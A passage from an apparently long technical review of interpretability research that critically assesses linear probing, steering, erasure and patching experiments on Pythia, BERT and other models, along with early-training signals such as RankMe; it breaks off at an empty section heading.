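If models first learned to represent the pairs and only later to use them, their answers should have started to improve later than the probe did. The answers started to improve at an estimated 1.15 times as many steps as the probe (a lag of 0.061 decades). The interval around this estimate runs from 0.8 to 1.6 times as many steps (−0.100 to 0.212 decades), so the result is consistent with no lag. However, the probe was already above the guessing rate at the first checkpoint, so it may have started to improve before then. In these data, the probe got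 ahead by improving faster and further, and it did not clearly start improving earlier.

### Decoding the scores

Ravulapalli and Chadha also tested whether Pythia-1.4B's scores lack the right answer. They fitted one logistic regression to the final hidden state and another to the model's scores for all 25 possible tasks, using different wording for the training, validation and test prompts. They compared the two decoders by log loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability a decoder gives to the right task. The table covers only the trials the model got wrong. It gives the log loss from the scores minus the log loss from the hidden state, so a positive difference would favour the hidden state.

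| Training step | Wrong answers | Accuracy from state | Accuracy from scores | Difference in log loss (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 232 | 4.7% | 2.6% | −1.811 (−2.053 to −1.564) |
| 143,000 | 193 | 14.0% | 18.1% | −0.007 (−0.179 to 0.162) |

Late in training, the hidden state had no detectable advantage on the model's errors. On all 250 test trials at that checkpoint, the difference was 0.096 in the hidden state's favour, but the interval again included zero. Ravulapalli and Chadha conclude that the gap between the probe and the model's answers does not establish that information is lost at the output.

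That is correct, but the test was too weak to rule out such a loss. The hidden-state decoder was right 14.0% of the time, below the 16.7% expected from guessing among the six tasks in the prompt. In the second implementation, a probe was right on 95.3% of the errors at the same checkpoint. The comparison was therefore made where the gap to be explained had almost disappeared. The new wording of the test prompts, the use of the final layer and the small training set may each have contributed.

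At step 1,000, the decoder fitted to the scores had a far lower log loss than the one fitted to the hidden state, even though the model computes the scores from the hidden state and they cannot contain more information. This shows how much the results depend on fitting the decoder. The researchers had only 20 training examples for each task, 500 in all, so a decoder was much easier to fit to the 25 scores than to the hidden state's roughly 2,000 coordinates.

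Some of the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's also arises before the output matrix. By the end of training, a probe at the best layer of Pythia-1.4B was 31.7 points more accurate than one at the final layer. A middle-layer probe can therefore be much more accurate than the model's answers even if the output matrix preserves all the information it receives.

The scores did improve during training. At step 1,000 the right task ranked second on 12 of 232 errors, and by the end it ranked second on 43 of 193. The median gap between its score and the top score fell from 2.9 to 1.6.

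Ravulapalli and Chadha also looked for a mismatch inside the network. They restricted one middle-layer probe to the directions that most affect the correct task's score, and another to the directions that separate the average states for different tasks. In Pythia-1.4B, the first probe performed worse relative to the second as training progressed, as one might expect if the output were becoming less able to use the information. This did not happen in the 6.9B model. The researchers also needed the correct label to find the first set of directions, so these may not be the ones the model normally relies on.

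### Repairing the wrong answers

Ravulapalli and Chadha also used steering to see which errors they could repair. At one layer they added a vector half as long as the hidden state, then ran the remaining layers. The vector pointed from the task the model had named towards either the right task (the oracle) or the probe's choice, or it pointed in a random direction. The table gives the share of errors that each kind of steering repaired.

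| Model | Training step | Oracle | Probe's choice | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,000 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 143,000 | 89% | 64% | 8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 13% | 8% | 2% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8,000 | 46% | 16% | 3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 143,000 | 87% | 55% | 8% |

When the probe picks the right task, it produces the same vector as the oracle, so any difference between their repair rates must come from errors on which the probe picked the wrong task. In the 1.4B model at step 8,000, the rates differ by 61 points, so the probe was wrong on at least 61% of the errors. By the end of training the difference is 25 points, so the probe may have been right on up to three-quarters of them. The probe's repair rate in this model probably rose in large part because it picked the right task more often, since the later layers already responded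 well to the oracle at step 8,000. In the 6.9B model, the oracle's repair rate nearly doubled after that step, so the layers' response to steering must have changed too.

Steering can also make correct answers wrong. Over all trials, steering towards the probe's choice lowered the 1.4B model's accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8% at step 8,000, but raised it from 32.3% to 75.3% at the end of training.

The late gain shows that a probe can extract enough from the hidden state to correct many answers, but not that the original scores lacked the answer. In Villuri and colleagues' small model, a constant corrected the answers because the scores already contained the information. In a separate measurement, Ravulapalli and colleagues found that the output was no less sensitive to the relevant direction on wrong trials than on correct ones, which also counts against a simple failure to read the hidden state.

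### Values that the model has to compute

In the binding task, the right answer is a word in the prompt. Ravulapalli and Chadha also tried tasks in which a model has to compute the answer, and gaps were harder to find in those.

The one clear success came from six models that followed a variable through Python programs. When a model gave the wrong value, a probe recovered the right one at 5.8 to 9.3 times the guessing rate. But the recovered value was the model's second choice in 29% to 41% of cases, and the probe did not do better than the model's scores in any of the six models. These results show a gap between the probe and the answer, but no sign that the output lacked the right value.

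On code taken from programming benchmarks, probes for a variable's final value did about as well as guessing among the values in the prompt. Intervening with a wrong value also repaired some answers in every model, so a repair was poor evidence that the probe had found the right value. In the box-tracking task, probes read the initial contents with 54% to 87% accuracy but the current contents with at most 29%. On CRUXEval-O, a benchmark that asks for a program's output, each model made only 7 to 12 errors, far fewer than the researchers' minimum of 40. These tests provide little evidence about whether models hold computed values that are missing from their answers.

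### Changes after pretraining

Later training can improve a model's answers and its probe accuracy by different amounts. Ravulapalli and Chadha compared OLMo-2-7B before and after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses. Errors on the binding task fell from 194 to 58 in 400 trials, a 34-point rise in accuracy. Probe accuracy rose by 17 points, from 78.7% to 95.3%, so fine-tuning closed much of the gap between the two.

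The gap moved the other way in Olmo-3-7B during reinforcement learning that rewarded good code. Over 2,400 steps, the model's accuracy with ten pairs fell from 59% to 51%, while probe accuracy showed no clear trend. In another set of measurements, the accuracy of a probe frozen before this training fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell from 86.4% to 79.2%. The frozen probe made the decline look about twice as large. Even the refitted probe's decline may not mean that the model lost information.

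### Hidden factual knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, avoid some of these problems by comparing rankings instead of single answers. For each question, they pair every correct candidate answer with every incorrect one. A model's knowledge, K, is the share of pairs in which a given score ranks the correct answer higher. They say a model has hidden knowledge when some score based on its internal states has a higher K than every score based on its output probabilities.

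Gekhman and colleagues give the example of a question about which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, three of them involving BMW, which makes an engine called the B58. That gives eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly, or two when adjusted for length. Asking the model whether each answer was correct, and scoring the answer by the probability of "yes", ranked five correctly. A linear probe ranked all eight correctly. But a badly placed cut-off can hide what a probe has found, as well as what the output contains. The probe gave even "Volvo Buses" a probability of only 0.465, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected every answer.

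Across about 1,700 questions for each of three models, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best of these output scores achieved. The advantage was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones even though the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison with the model's answer. Adding a constant to every candidate's score does not change K, so K avoids the problem of the model that always says yes. Other distortions can affect K, such as a bias against long answers or rare names. Gekhman and colleagues fitted their probe to 2,000 labelled examples but used all three output scores without fitting. Their definition requires the probe to beat every function of the output probabilities, but they tested only those three. A decoder trained on the same examples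 to combine and correct the output scores might have closed part of the gap.

The finding about 1,000 attempts does establish a practical limit, because a model will almost never generate a very improbable answer, whatever its hidden states contain. Choosing the generated answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the right answer to the list whenever the model had failed to generate it raised accuracy further, to 32.0%.

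### What would establish a loss

A test also has to state which scores count as the output. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed models an image and asked, for example, whether it contained a blue cylinder, then fitted linear probes to predict properties of the object. In Qwen3-VL-8B, probes predicted the object's colour with 85% accuracy from the best hidden layer but only 14% from the scores for "Yes" and "No", hardly above chance. Probes on the 30 to 40 highest output scores reached 84%. A test that used only the two answer scores would have suggested that the output had lost the colour.

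In principle, a language model's scores for its whole vocabulary usually preserve all the information in its final hidden state. The vocabulary has far more tokens than the hidden state has coordinates, so one can solve for the hidden state from the scores unless the output matrix is degenerate. Otherwise, information can be lost at this stage only when one considers a smaller set of scores, such as those for the 25 tasks in the binding experiment or the ten digits in arithmetic.

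Given such a set, one could use the same labelled examples to fit one decoder to the scores alone and another to both the scores and the hidden state. With ideal decoders, the difference in their log loss on new examples would be H(Z | S) − H(Z | R). *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) takes a similar approach to detecting wrong answers and finds that a poorer output baseline can make the hidden states seem to add more, even while the combined detector gets worse. Villuri and colleagues found that when models wrote out their own conclusions, a baseline of ten visible features, such as length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did.

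Real decoders are not ideal, so the decoder for the scores should be flexible enough to use their full pattern, and the hidden state's advantage should persist as the training set grows. Researchers could also remove a known amount of information from the scores, for example by rounding them, to check that their test can detect the loss. They should analyze errors separately, because averaging over all trials could hide a loss that occurs only in the errors.

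For the Collatz network, one would train two probes to predict each correct digit of the answer, one from the final decoder state and the other from the eight scores the network gives to the possible digits. If the probe on the state consistently did better, the last matrix would be discarding useful information. If both did equally well but the network still output the wrong digit, the cause would be how the network weighs its scores or a calculation that earlier layers had not finished.

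## Does the network use what the probe reads?

A quantity can be readable in the hidden states, and even in the output scores, without affecting the answer. To test whether it does, researchers change a hidden state, or a connection between two positions, and see whether the answer changes.

### Four interventions and their controls

Almost any change to a network does some harm, so each intervention needs a control that makes a comparable change at random.

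Gomezjurado used erasing on parity. Erasing replaces a hidden state h with h′ = h − (h·u)u, where u is a unit vector. For example, if h = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), then h·u = 2 and the new state is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along u. The control erases the same number of random directions.

Steering adds a direction instead:

h′ = h + λu

The constant λ sets the strength of the push. If a network relies on a parity direction, a push towards "odd" should make it treat some even numbers as odd. The control is a push of the same length in a random direction.

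Patching copies the hidden state at one layer and position from one run of the network into another. The second run usually has a slightly altered input that the network gets wrong, and the recovery is

(score after patching − altered score) / (original score − altered score)

The score is 1 if the patch fully restores the original answer and 0 if it does nothing. Patches at other positions, or from unrelated inputs, can serve as controls. A whole state contains much more than one quantity, so a more precise version copies only the component along u. Its control copies the component along a random direction instead.

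The last intervention cuts an attention link, so one position can no longer read another. Attention uses the softmax function to turn a score for each readable position into a weight. Setting one score to −∞ makes its weight zero, and the other weights grow so that they still add up to 1. The control cuts a randomly chosen link. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) uses such cuts on prompts containing a time, a subject and a relation. The predictions got worse when the subject's tokens or the final position could not read the time, but hardly changed when the relation's tokens could not.

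### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced erasure as a test of whether a network uses a property. They erase the property with iterative nullspace projection, which fits a linear probe, removes the probe's directions from all the hidden states, and repeats both steps until a new probe does little better than always giving the most common label. If this harms the network's performance on its own task more than removing the same number of random directions does, they conclude that the network was using the property.

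They tried this on BERT's last hidden states, which have 768 coordinates. Before any erasure, BERT predicted words with 94% accuracy.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasing | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
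| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could decode the starts and ends of phrases well above the baseline, but erasing this information did not hurt the network's performance. This is the standard example of a property that is decodable but unused.

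The example is hard to interpret because BERT could see the word it was predicting, so it mostly had to repeat that word, and phrase boundaries help little with that. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.9% without phrase starts and 56.2% without phrase ends, compared with 57.5% and 57.3%, respectively, after random removal. So BERT may have made slight use of phrase ends. Elazar and colleagues suggest that layers before the point of erasure may also have used the boundaries. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) addresses this by erasing a property at a chosen layer and measuring the effect on both later layers and the task.

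### Erasing too much

The first row of the table shows a problem with the method. Removing 738 of 768 directions destroys nearly everything in the hidden state, whichever directions they are, and the random control did almost as much damage.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and got an even worse result. In their run, iterative nullspace projection needed 765 projections to remove the 45 part-of-speech tags. This lowered word accuracy to 14.6%, but removing random directions lowered it further, to 4.9%, so the test gave no evidence that BERT used parts of speech.

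They then tried two methods that remove fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per class, 45 in this case, each running from the average state of all other classes to the average state of that class. LEACE also removed 45, and it provably leaves no linear information about the property. After either method, a new probe for part of speech scored between 16% and 17%, not far above the 13% for always giving the most common tag.

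| Method | Word accuracy after erasing part of speech | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative nullspace projection | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 71.0% | 94.0% |

These methods provide convincing evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. The estimated effect is 23 to 29 percentage points, much smaller than the 82 in the original experiment. Most of that original drop probably came from damage to other information.

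### Erasing too little

Erasing a single direction has the opposite problem, because the network may hold the same quantity in other directions, as in Jiang's example of a state with two copies. If later layers read a copy that the probe missed, the researcher will wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the quantity.

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, found signs that BERT stores some syntactic information more than once. They estimated how much information its hidden states contained about each word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The first half of the coordinates contained 2.2 nats, the second half 2.6, and all of them together 2.7. If the two halves had contained entirely different information, the total would have been 4.8.

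To remedy this, they hid a random part of the hidden state from the probe at each training step, so that the probe could not rely on one copy of the information. They then altered hidden states until the probe read a different sentence structure from them. Earlier work with ordinary probes had found no sign that such changes affected the answers of a version of BERT trained to answer questions, but they found an effect using the new probes.

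Jiang recommends fitting a new probe after the erasure as a simple check. In the bracket network where a new probe did as well as the original, deleting the direction still reduced task accuracy by nearly a third, so losing depth information can't have caused the drop. In a pretrained Mamba model that Jiang fine-tuned on parity, deleting the direction reduced accuracy by only 0.02%. Without the check, a researcher might conclude that this model did not use parity, even though its task was to output parity.

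Jiang then kept removing directions until no linear probe could beat chance or the number removed reached a fixed limit. The two main pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, but less than 3% when random subspaces of the same size were removed. This reverses the earlier conclusion, although the method is the same iterative projection that did so much unintended damage in BERT. The random control may also be too mild. Hidden states often vary mostly along a few directions, so removing random directions can eliminate much less of the variation than removing the ones that probes find.

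The same doubt applies to the parity direction in the Collatz network. Deleting it lowered performance by at most 8.2 percentage points, but that drop does not show how much the decoder depends on parity unless a new probe fails to read parity after the deletion.

A good erasure removes all of the target and nothing else. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) measures both requirements with separate probes, fitted on data that the intervention did not use. Suppose an erasure should remove information about whether a subject is singular or plural, and the separate probe then gives "singular" a probability of p. The score for completeness is 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, which is 1 when the probe rates singular and plural equally probable and 0.2 when p is 0.9. For an intervention that changes singular to plural, the score is the probability of "plural". A second score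 measures how little the probe's predictions for other properties change.

In tests on BERT, the methods that did better on one score tended to do worse on the other, and none was reliable at every layer. Erasing a property was much less reliable than setting it to a different value. This favours setting a new value and checking whether the answer changes to match. However, the comparison covers only one model and one task, choosing between singular and plural verbs.

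### Bracket depth and the link to the open bracket

Sharma and colleagues combined several interventions in their bracket networks, which had two layers and one attention head per layer. The strings used 20 or more types of bracket. To close `([{` correctly, a network must find the most recent unclosed bracket, `{`, and write its partner. The main accuracy measure covers only closing brackets at least ten characters after their partners.

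In the second layer, the position that predicts a closing bracket gave about 98% of its attention to the correct open bracket. In networks trained on four harder versions of the task, cutting this attention link lowered accuracy by 0.967, from almost 1, while cutting a random link lowered it by 0.014. Erasing the depth direction from the residual stream of these networks did not change accuracy at all, although the depth probe's R² was between 0.71 and 0.89. Sharma and colleagues conclude that depth is decodable but the networks rely on the link.

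They also erased directions for distance, the number of steps between two brackets in the tree of nested pairs. In the 64-coordinate network, erasing the probe's two main directions did not reduce performance, while erasing two random directions reduced it by 20 percentage points. With eight directions, the drops were 1.5 points for the probe's directions and 48.5 points for random ones. However, the distance probe was poor, with an R² of −0.17 even on ordinary strings, so distance is not a strong example of a decodable quantity.

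The result for attention is solid. The random link is a weak control because it usually carries very little of the attention, but no other link carries a share comparable to the true link's. Cutting the true link removes information and also increases the remaining 2% of the attention about fiftyfold, so the network receives a strong signal from the wrong positions.

The conclusion about depth is much less secure, mainly because the erasure took place after the last layer, in the hidden state that the probes read. Only the output matrix uses that state, and computing its output requires only the type of the open bracket. Depth could help the network find the right bracket in earlier layers, but erasing it after the last layer would not test this.

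Another of their experiments shows that the erasure can miss a quantity the network certainly uses. A probe could read the type of the open bracket from the final state with 100% accuracy, but erasing the probe's direction did far less damage than cutting the link. A single direction cannot hold all the differences between 20 types, so the erasure probably left most of them in place. Sharma and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that the network uses the bracket's type in attention and not in the residual stream. But the output matrix reads only from the residual stream, so the type must have been there in a form the matrix could use.

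Evidence in the appendix also suggests that the search uses the probe's directions. Attention scores come from two vectors, a query at the position that reads and a key at the position it may read from. Removing the probe's directions from both lowered attention to the right bracket by 0.78 to 0.89, depending on how many directions the researchers removed. They give no random control for this test, and random removals from the residual stream were very damaging. Still, it would be wrong to conclude that the networks don't use what the probes read.

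In the patching experiment, restoring the original state at the closing position recovered none of the answer when done before the second layer's attention, and all of it when done afterwards. As Sharma and colleagues note, the full recovery follows from the architecture, because the output depends only on that state once attention has finished. The failure of the earlier patches is therefore the evidence that the search happens in the second layer.

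Cutting one link can also leave a second route open. In a follow-up with short English sentences, four networks had to match a verb to its subject. Cutting the second layer's link from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of them. The fourth also passed the information through the first layer and failed only when the researchers cut both links.

These results are not direct evidence about the delay between a feature becoming decodable and outputs improving, because these networks showed no such delay and the interventions took place only after training. Studying the delay requires intervening on a network at successive training checkpoints.

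### Steering through training

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) did this for six sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000. The four groups of tasks included some with distracting words and some in which the right answer differed from what the model would normally predict.

At every checkpoint Xun measured how well a linear probe could read the target, how well the model's own answer score separated the same examples, and how much steering along the probe's direction changed that score. The answer score was the score of a chosen answer token minus the highest score of any other token. Xun compared the average change e with the changes from random pushes of the same length at the same place:

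z = (e − mean of the random changes) / (standard deviation of the random changes)

The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every model size from the first checkpoint. The answer scores improved much later, as the table shows for the four models with complete results.

| Model | Step 1,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.647 | 0.527 | 0.607 | 0.711 |
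| Pythia-2.8B | 0.534 | 0.621 | 0.791 | 0.968 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.569 | 0.570 | 0.875 | 0.896 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.524 | 0.561 | 0.752 | 0.909 |

Steering had no detectable effect (a z between −2 and 2) in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. In four of the five exceptions, all at step 1,000 or 2,000, steering towards the answer made it less likely. The only positive effect was in Pythia-12B at step 8,000, with a z of 2.49, and it had gone by step 16,000. Chance is enough to explain the five exceptions. If steering never had any effect, about two of 48 independent results would still fall outside −2 to 2, and five or more would do so about 7% of the time.

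Xun concludes that features become readable first, then affect the model's answers, and only much later, if at all, become useful for steering. The rise in the answer scores is the best-supported part of this conclusion. The scores are measured by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, so a badly placed cut-off cannot explain the rise. Xun also says the rise came later in larger models, but the table doesn't show a consistent order. The 6.9B model was ahead of the 2.8B model at step 32,000, and the 1B model finished last.

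The probe results show little about development during training. Xun has no checkpoint at step 0, so the targets may have been readable before training, perhaps from the words of the prompt. From step 1,000 on, the probes were at their ceiling, so they could not show further improvement.

The ceiling also undermines the claim about order. Xun reports that readability came first in all 11 cases that qualified for the sequence analysis. But by Xun's definition, a case qualifies only if its milestones come in the expected order, and readability can hardly come second when the probe is already at its ceiling at the first checkpoint.

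### The strength of the push

The steering results depend on how far Xun moved the hidden states. The reported effects come from pushes of length 1, whatever the size of the model, and a push this short hardly affected the output in any direction. The largest reported effect was a change of 0.016 in the answer score, which changes the odds between two tokens by less than 2%. Random pushes of the same length typically changed the score by about 0.03 in the two largest models.

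Whether a push of length 1 was short depends on what it is compared with. In Pythia-12B at step 1,000, the typical component of a hidden state along the probe's direction was 0.038, so the push was about 26 times as large. By the end of training, the component had grown to 2.16, so the same push was less than half its size and may not have been enough to move a state from one class to the other. The small early component also raises the possibility that the states hardly vary along the probe's direction, as with the parity direction that Jiang found in Mamba. In that case, later layers would be unlikely to respond to it.

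Xun argues that the pushes were strong enough because the effect stayed flat over a range of strengths. But Xun doesn't list those strengths, and if they were all low, a stronger push along the probe's direction might still work. Matching the strength of the random pushes doesn't rule this out.

Xun also divides the effect by the typical component along the direction. This ratio is only about 0.1% at the end of training, which Xun takes as evidence that the model increasingly ignores the feature. But the component grew as much as 57-fold while the push stayed the same length, so the ratio would fall even if the model's response to the push did not change.

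Ravulapalli and colleagues used much longer pushes in their binding task. They added

α · ‖h‖ · u

where ‖h‖ is the length of the hidden state and u points from the average state for the model's answer to the average state for the probe's answer. If a state has 2,048 coordinates of typical size 1, its length is about 45, and with α = 0.5 the push has a length of about 23 instead of 1.

At the end of training, steering at this strength corrected most of the errors in two Pythia models, including one of a size that Xun tested. The table shows how accuracy on all trials changed with steering strength in four of the eight models Ravulapalli and colleagues steered.

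| Model | Gain at α = 0.5 | Gain at α = 1 | Gain at α = 2 | Correct answers kept, α = 0.5 | Correct answers kept, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 43.0 points | 44.3 | 45.3 | 93% | 93% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 37.0 | 38.5 | 40.2 | 79% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.2 | 8.5 | 5.0 | 79% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 86% | 46% |

In the Pythia models the effect was already close to its maximum at α = 0.5. In the other two, stronger pushes did more harm than good. Across all eight models, random pushes at α = 0.5 repaired 2% to 18% of errors.

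Given this contrast, Xun's late results probably reflect the strength of the push, but the comparison is not a direct test. The two studies used different tasks and measured different effects, and Ravulapalli and colleagues aimed each push at a particular word. They also tried no strength below 0.5, so we can't tell from their results how strong a push must be before the network responds.

The early results are harder to dismiss. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that at step 1,000, pushing Pythia-1.4B's hidden state towards the right word repaired very few errors, even when the push was half the state's length. Perhaps the later layers could not yet use the direction, as Xun would argue. But the binding probe was still weak at that step, so the direction may have been wrong. One could separate these explanations by steering at several strengths on a task where the probe succeeds early. One of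 those strengths could be the distance between the average states of the two classes, which is roughly how far a state would have to move to look like a member of the other class.

Even if a strong push along the probe's direction changes the output as expected, the unmodified network may not use that direction. The push can produce hidden states that never occur naturally, and later layers may respond to them in unusual ways. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which an intervention changed the output as if a feature had changed, but through a normally inactive pathway.

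### Which parts of a probe's direction matter

When erasing or steering a direction has an effect, the effect may come from only part of that direction. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They instructed the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions falsely with "True" or "False". A direction at layer 20 separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

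They broke the hidden states down with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each state as a sum of a few features out of 16,384:

h ≈ Σ f_i d_i

The score of a probe with weights w is approximately Σ f_i (w·d_i), where d_i is the direction of feature i and f_i is how active the feature is. Each feature contributes its activity times its alignment with the probe.

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by the size of their alignment, |w·d_i|, and separately by how much a small change in f_i would change the difference between the model's scores for "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one. They then erased sets of 16 features by subtracting f_i d_i for each.

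| Features erased | Answers that changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Erasing the features most aligned with the probe changed half as many answers as erasing those high in both rankings, even though it removed more than twice as much of the hidden state's length. A large probe weight is therefore a poor indicator that the model uses a feature.

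The study's title overstates its results. Erasing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the model depended on it to some extent. The most effective set of 16 features also came from the probe, once the researchers accounted for each feature's activity. The contrast is mostly between the weight a probe gives a feature and how much the feature adds to the score.

The changes were also lopsided. In one test, erasing the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. Erasing sets a component to zero, which isn't neutral if the component is normally positive. Here it acted much like steering towards "False". Replacing each component with its average would remove the differences between statements without steering the answers this way.

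*Much Easier Said Than Done* (2022) examined four image classifiers, including ResNet-101, and found only a weak relationship between the units that probes pick out and the units whose removal harms performance. How selectively a unit responded to particular classes, combined with its average activity, predicted the harm better.

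## Does early decodability forecast later behaviour?

A decodable feature can help forecast later behaviour even if the network doesn't use it yet. If carries always became decodable several thousand training steps before a network learned to add, a probe for carries could forecast addition, whatever the reason for the delay.

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, looked for warning signs of this kind in six transformers with 405,000 to 151 million parameters. Each network trained on eight tasks at once: copying, reversing and sorting short lists, comparing two numbers, finding the parity of a string of bits, adding, multiplying and taking remainders. Each task had three levels of difficulty, giving 144 combinations of task, level and network. Billa dated acquisition to the first checkpoint at which accuracy reached 50% and stayed at least that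 high for three checkpoints in a row. All but two of the 144 combinations met this criterion.

### Probes just before acquisition

At each checkpoint, Billa fitted a logistic regression to the final-layer hidden states to predict the next correct character of the answer. The published scores come from the last checkpoint before the network acquired the task. In the smallest network, the probe correctly predicted 75% of characters in two-digit addition, 79% in remainders and 87% in parity, while the network got 43%, 46% and 49% of answers right. Billa concludes that the hidden states contain the answer before the network can produce it.

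Much of this gap comes from comparing characters with whole answers. At 75% accuracy per digit, exact match on three-digit answers would be about 42% if errors were independent, so the addition probe may have done no better than the network's own output. The parity answers are the words ODD and EVEN, which the networks write letter by letter. If the probe reads states from a run that includes the correct earlier letters, only the first letter depends on the parity. A probe that guesses that letter and completes the spelling gets six out of seven letters right, or 86%. The five networks' parity probes scored between 87% and 94%.

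The remainders are better evidence, because nearly nine in ten answers have a single digit. The probe's 33-point lead on them is too large to be a sampling error, even though Billa had only 200 examples per task for fitting and testing. But the lead in time is only 100 steps, the interval between checkpoints at that stage of training, which is too short to be of much use as a warning.

### Collapse, recovery and then accuracy

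Billa's main warning sign needs no labels. RankMe estimates how many dimensions a set of hidden states effectively fills. Billa took the final-layer states for 200 examples of a task as the rows of a matrix H and computed its singular values σ_i, which measure how far the states extend along a set of perpendicular directions. Then

RankMe(H) = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i), with p_i = σ_i / Σ_j σ_j

If two singular values are equal and the rest are zero, RankMe is 2. If the two instead make up 0.9 and 0.1 of their sum, RankMe is about 1.4, because the states lie mostly along one direction.

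On every task and in every network, RankMe dropped sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 steps and later recovered. For remainders, it fell to about 2 at all model sizes. On the hard tasks (addition, remainders and multiplication), accuracy rose only after the recovery. Billa calls a measure a precursor if its turning point, here the lowest value of RankMe, comes before acquisition. RankMe was a precursor in all 54 combinations of hard task, model size and random seed. It gave no usable warning on easy tasks, which the larger networks learned while RankMe was dropping.

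The perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems, because Billa classed tasks as hard when the networks learned them late. At the middle level of difficulty, that took at least 2,600 steps, whereas the collapse was over by about step 1,000 on every task. Anything that happens in the first 1,000 steps will come before the networks learn the hard tasks. For instance, the end of the learning rate's planned warm-up, at step 1,000, would have been just as reliable a precursor.

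RankMe also doesn't distinguish the tasks a network will learn from those it won't. It collapsed on multiplication even in the smallest network, which never learned to multiply two two-digit numbers. The depth of the collapse also didn't predict the order in which a network would learn the hard tasks. At best, the collapse is a sign that the network is reorganising.

Billa's longest lead comes from Pythia-2.8B. Billa screened seven extra benchmarks for one that the model learned late and chose a logical deduction task that requires putting objects in order. RankMe on these prompts reached its minimum at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000. The model's accuracy was zero until step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. The reported gap of about 49,000 steps apparently runs from the recovery to the 24% mark. With the 50% criterion, the gap would be about 142,000 steps.

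RankMe hit its minimum equally early on the seven standard benchmarks, which the model learned much sooner, so the gap between the minimum and learning depends almost entirely on when the model learned the task. In Pythia-410M, RankMe collapsed and recovered on the same deduction prompts, but accuracy peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%, so the collapse did not predict lasting improvement.

### An earlier sign in the output

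The order of events also depends on how one measures behaviour. The log-probability of the correct answer crossed the midpoint between its initial and final values 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy reached 50%. Billa prefers accuracy because the networks still got only 0% to 15% of answers right at that midpoint. Accuracy is a sensible way to define having a capability, but a forecaster would want log-probability because it changes earlier.

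The table shows the share of hard tasks, at all three levels, on which the RankMe minimum came first. In the middle columns, the timing of behaviour is based on how far the log-probability had moved towards its final value.

| Network | 25% of the way | 50% | 75% | 90% | Accuracy of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405,000 parameters | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.8 million | 0% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
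| 7.4 million | 0% | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25.2 million | 0% | 33% | 89% | 100% | 89% |
| 85 million | 0% | 22% | 78% | 100% | 89% |

In no network did RankMe reach its minimum before the log-probability had moved a quarter of the way. The output scores were already improving when the hidden states were at their most compressed, so it isn't true in general that the geometry changes first and behaviour follows. (A live forecast couldn't use these exact thresholds, because they depend on the final log-probability.)

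### Progress measures on a flat plateau

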